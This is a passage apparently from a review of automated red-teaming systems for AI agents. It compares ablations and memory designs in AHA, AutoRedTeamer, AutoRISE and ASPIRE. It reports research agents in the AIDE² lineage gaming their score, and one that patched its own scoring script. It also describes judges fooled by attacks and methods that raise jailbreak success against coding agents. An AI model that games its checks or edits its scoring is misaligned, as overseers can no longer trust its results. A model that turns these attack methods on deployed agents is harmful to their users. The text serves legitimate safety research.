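Removing the critic had its largest effect on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful requests spread over several messages, with Claude Code running the model MiniMax-M2.7. The success rate during the search hardly changed, falling from 74.00 to 72.46 percent. On the held-out cases, it fell from 75.56 percent (68 of 90) to 57.78 percent (52 of 90). The number of explanations that worked on at least one held-out case fell from ten to seven.

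The success rate inside the loop could hide this loss because repeated successes count as much as new ones. The agent also chooses its own cases during the search and can return to a category where it has already succeeded. On the held-out test, it must attack nine cases from each of ten categories.

Suppose each idea suits one category, where it succeeds 75 percent of the time, and attacks succeed 20 percent of the time in a category with no suitable idea. A search with seven ideas, each suited to a different category, can keep scoring 75 percent by staying in those seven categories. Across all ten categories, it would score 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 20, or 58.5 percent.

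Selection can widen the gap, since a search that keeps its highest-scoring candidates also keeps overrated ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists audits inside the search, like AHA's critic, as one remedy.

Across all 18 settings, the critic appears to matter less than it does in this one case. Removing the critic lowered held-out success in 13 settings, made no difference in two and raised success in three, with an average loss of 5.8 points. The table gives held-out success averaged over the three models.

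| Benchmark and target agent | Full system | No critic | No repeated confirmation | No refutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard, Claude Code | 77.4% | 64.1% | 74.4% | 58.9% |
| AgentHazard, Codex | 74.8% | 63.7% | 73.0% | 51.9% |
| AgentDyn, Claude Code | 25.0% | 22.0% | 18.5% | 19.6% |
| AgentDyn, Codex | 20.2% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 10.7% |
| DTap, Claude Code | 47.6% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 37.1% |
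| DTap, Codex | 36.7% | 32.7% | 33.0% | 23.5% |

Removing the refutation test lowered success the most, by 13.4 points on average, with drops in every setting. Without the test, the system accepted an explanation whenever the judge recorded a success, even if the attack had worked for a different reason.

It is hard to say why the critic helped where it did, because the experiment removed all four of the critic's checks together. The drop in performance might come from narrower coverage, reused templates, gaming of the judge or vaguer hypotheses. The critic also gives advice, which might help the search even if the critic never caught a problem. Mao and colleagues conclude that it screens out explanations that don't generalise, but they don't report how varied the attacks were without it.

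The search without the critic may also have been shorter. The full search in the MiniMax case had 100 rounds. A success rate of 72.46 percent fits 50 successes in 69 attempts and no other whole-number result within the 100-round limit. If the search ended after 69 rounds, it had less time to find ideas. (Attempts that exceeded their token or time budget don't count, so there could have been a few more rounds.)

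No search was repeated, so chance differences between searches could explain some of the results. The number of audits doesn't predict the size of the effect of removing the critic. In the four settings where the critic reviewed the search ten times, removing it lowered the score by 17.8 points in one and 12.2 in another, made no difference in the third, and raised the score by 3.6 in the fourth.

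Gaming the judge is probably not the main reason for the loss on AgentHazard, because the same language model judges the search and the held-out test, so a trick that fools it in one would tend to work in the other. For the same reason, the held-out scores may be too high. Mao and colleagues note that this judge sometimes counts a refusal as a success. During the search, AHA rejects a success if the hypothesis failed, but the held-out test relies on the judge alone. On AgentDyn and DTap, programs check the result instead.

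### What other attackers remember

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives its attacker a memory of past cases and the attack methods chosen for them. A separate table records how often each method has worked, how often it has been used and what it costs. For a new case, the attacker looks up similar old ones, and a language model chooses a method or combination of methods. The model is told to try neglected methods as well as proven ones. The attacker can learn from these records that a method usually works, but not why it works.

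In *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent edits the code that generates attacks and keeps an edit only if a combined score improves. This code is the system's main memory, but the agent also writes its hypotheses and observations in a scratchpad. Success makes up 60 percent of the score, and variety of meaning, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of targets make up 10 percent each.

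With these weights, the score can rise even when the attacks become much less varied. If nothing else changes, an edit that raises the success rate by ten points can reduce the average distance between attacks by almost 0.6 and still raise the score. The novelty term compares attacks only with those from the last three cycles, so an attack last used before then counts as new.

Gautam and colleagues compared three versions of AutoRISE against GPT-4.1 for 30 cycles each. Average success over the last 13 cycles was 46 percent when the agent could change only numbers (such as how often to use each technique), 64 percent when it could also add techniques to a library, and 79 percent when it could rewrite the whole program. The agent with the library added seven techniques, but variety levelled off at about 0.40 however large the library became, and each addition made the attacks more novel for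 only one or two cycles.

Even the unrestricted version came to rely on a few techniques. In the run against four moderately resistant models, three techniques produced 90 percent of the successes. In the run against two models that were more resistant, two techniques produced 97 percent, one for each model. However, attacks from this narrower run transferred better to three unfamiliar models from other companies, succeeding 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 36.3 percent for the other run. A narrow attacker can therefore find attacks that work on other models, but a tester would still have only two findings.

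*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) stores advice about how to search, such as when to change approach or give up on a route. Each entry records when it applies and whether it comes from a success or a failure. If evidence from the current target contradicts the advice, the system weakens or ignores it. A separate map of the target marks each route as untested, supported, blocked, conditional or saturated.

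Adding the advice raised success by about seven points on each of two benchmarks, averaged over four attacker models. He et al. report only success rates for this test, so the results don't show whether the memory also prevented repetition. Another of their experiments measures variety. ASPIRE normally uses one agent to explore new weaknesses and another to develop promising ones. Together they found 96 distinct weaknesses. On its own, the exploring agent found 81 and the developing agent only 24, even though the developing agent had the higher success rate (45.5 versus 40.0 percent). The comparison is somewhat unfair because the developing agent could work only on ideas from an initial survey of the target.

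Mao and colleagues compared AHA's explanations with what five other methods store. Held-out success averaged 47.0 percent for AHA and 32.8 percent for AutoRISE's program, the best of the five. Part of the difference arises because AHA's research agents used stronger models than most of its rivals did. When AHA used the rivals' model against one of the targets, its success on AgentHazard fell from 85.6 to 70.0 percent, tying the best rival. It still had a clear lead on AgentDyn and a slight one on DTap over the methods using the same model. DTap's own published attacks, which need no search, did slightly better on average than AHA.

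### When a record of success becomes a trap

A memory can prevent repetition by showing which attempts failed and how often the agent has tried each idea, but it can cause repetition if the agent uses it mainly to look up what worked.

Suppose two methods both succeed half the time. After four attempts with each, method A happens to have three successes and method B one. An agent that always picks the method with the better record will use only A. With more attempts, A's recorded success rate settles near 50 percent, but B's stays at 25 percent because the agent never tries it again. The agent has to try B to correct this mistake, and more memory doesn't help.

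A standard remedy, called UCB1, adds a bonus for methods with few attempts. If method k has an average success rate p̂ₖ after nₖ attempts, out of N in total, its priority is

$$\hat p_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_k}}$$

After 40 attempts with A at 50 percent and four with B at 25 percent, the priorities are 0.93 and 1.63, so the agent tries B next. The bonus shrinks as B accumulates attempts. It keeps the agent from neglecting methods already on the list, but it can't add new ones.

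Records of failure can also mislead. AHA labels its refuted ideas as ones not to explore again, which saves effort if the refutation was sound. But an idea may fail because the attack was clumsy or the chosen case didn't suit it, and an update to the target could make a failed idea work later. AHA has a procedure for retesting doubtful explanations, but few met the conditions for a retest, and it used the procedure in only 18 of its 1,228 rounds.

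Even AHA's checks don't guarantee varied attacks. On AgentHazard, with Codex running Kimi-K2.6, the system had eight accepted explanations, but the model choosing among them picked the same one for 56 of the 90 held-out cases. That explanation had nine confirmations and five refutations, and attacks based on it succeeded in 31 of the 56 cases. A stored explanation can spread through an attacker's output much as a successful opening phrase did in Tava's experiments.

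### Keeping attempts on the assigned objective

None of these memories prevents objective drift, because a record of successful attacks on easier objectives could lead an attacker towards those objectives. AutoRedTeamer therefore checks relevance separately and replaces any revised test case that has moved too far from the original risk. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (2023) had already used a language model to discard off-goal attempts before they reached the target.

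This kind of filter removes the attempt, whereas AdvGRPO's faithfulness score lowers the attempt's reward. A filter that checks only for a broad subject can miss a shift to milder requests, and so can Rainbow Teaming's categories. AHA limits this by setting a specific harmful outcome for each case, which the judge then looks for.

The filter can also be too strict. It may discard an indirect attack that looks irrelevant but is an early step towards the objective. Zhou and colleagues count relevance as part of their aim, but they mainly report success rates, which don't show how many useful attempts the filter removed.

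### A lineage that gamed its score less

Gaming doesn't always increase as an agent optimises for longer. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code. It changes how the agent searches and manages its memory, but not the underlying language model. In an eight-day run, it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

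The researchers then tested three agents from this lineage on a kind of task that had not been used to choose the rewrites. Each agent had to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. It could see how fast a program ran in isolation, but the researchers also measured whether the speedup held when the program was used in training a model. The original agent gamed its score by this measure in 55 percent of cases, the agent from step 47 in 39 percent and the final agent in 32 percent. An agent that people had developed over two years did so in 39 percent.

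With 38 cases per agent, these rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The fall from first to last is fairly large, but the last step is a difference of three cases. The rates also come from a single lineage, although the researchers completed two other runs of the same kind.

One possible reason is that AIDE² selected rewrites by a score that the agent being rewritten never saw. The agent worked towards a public score, and the system then graded its solution on private data. A rewrite that made the agent better at exploiting the public score would gain nothing unless the agent's solutions also did well on the private data. Askarbekuly and colleagues' redesigned test also separated the public score from a held-out one, but the held-out score didn't influence the search.

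The rewrites themselves may also have helped. The final agent's instructions include a reminder that its solutions will face a hidden test. It chooses among five general strategies using UCB1 and random sampling, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so in one example nearly everything it produced descended from a single draft. The final agent also reads a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, plus up to three recurring errors when bugs are common. Srikanth and colleagues can't say which changes reduced the gaming, but they exclude at least one, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, because it never changed which solution the agent chose.

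In one task, the scoring script crashed whenever a test failed, and AIDE² patched it. The patch was useful, but a system that can change its scoring script could also damage it.

The lineage is encouraging, but it wasn't an attacker, and a program could measure the outcomes of its tasks. An attacker could use the same separation by selecting its stored ideas by their success on hidden cases. AHA used its held-out cases only for the final evaluation, so the loss that appeared there without the critic came too late to guide the search. Hidden cases would not help against a faulty judge if the same judge scored them.
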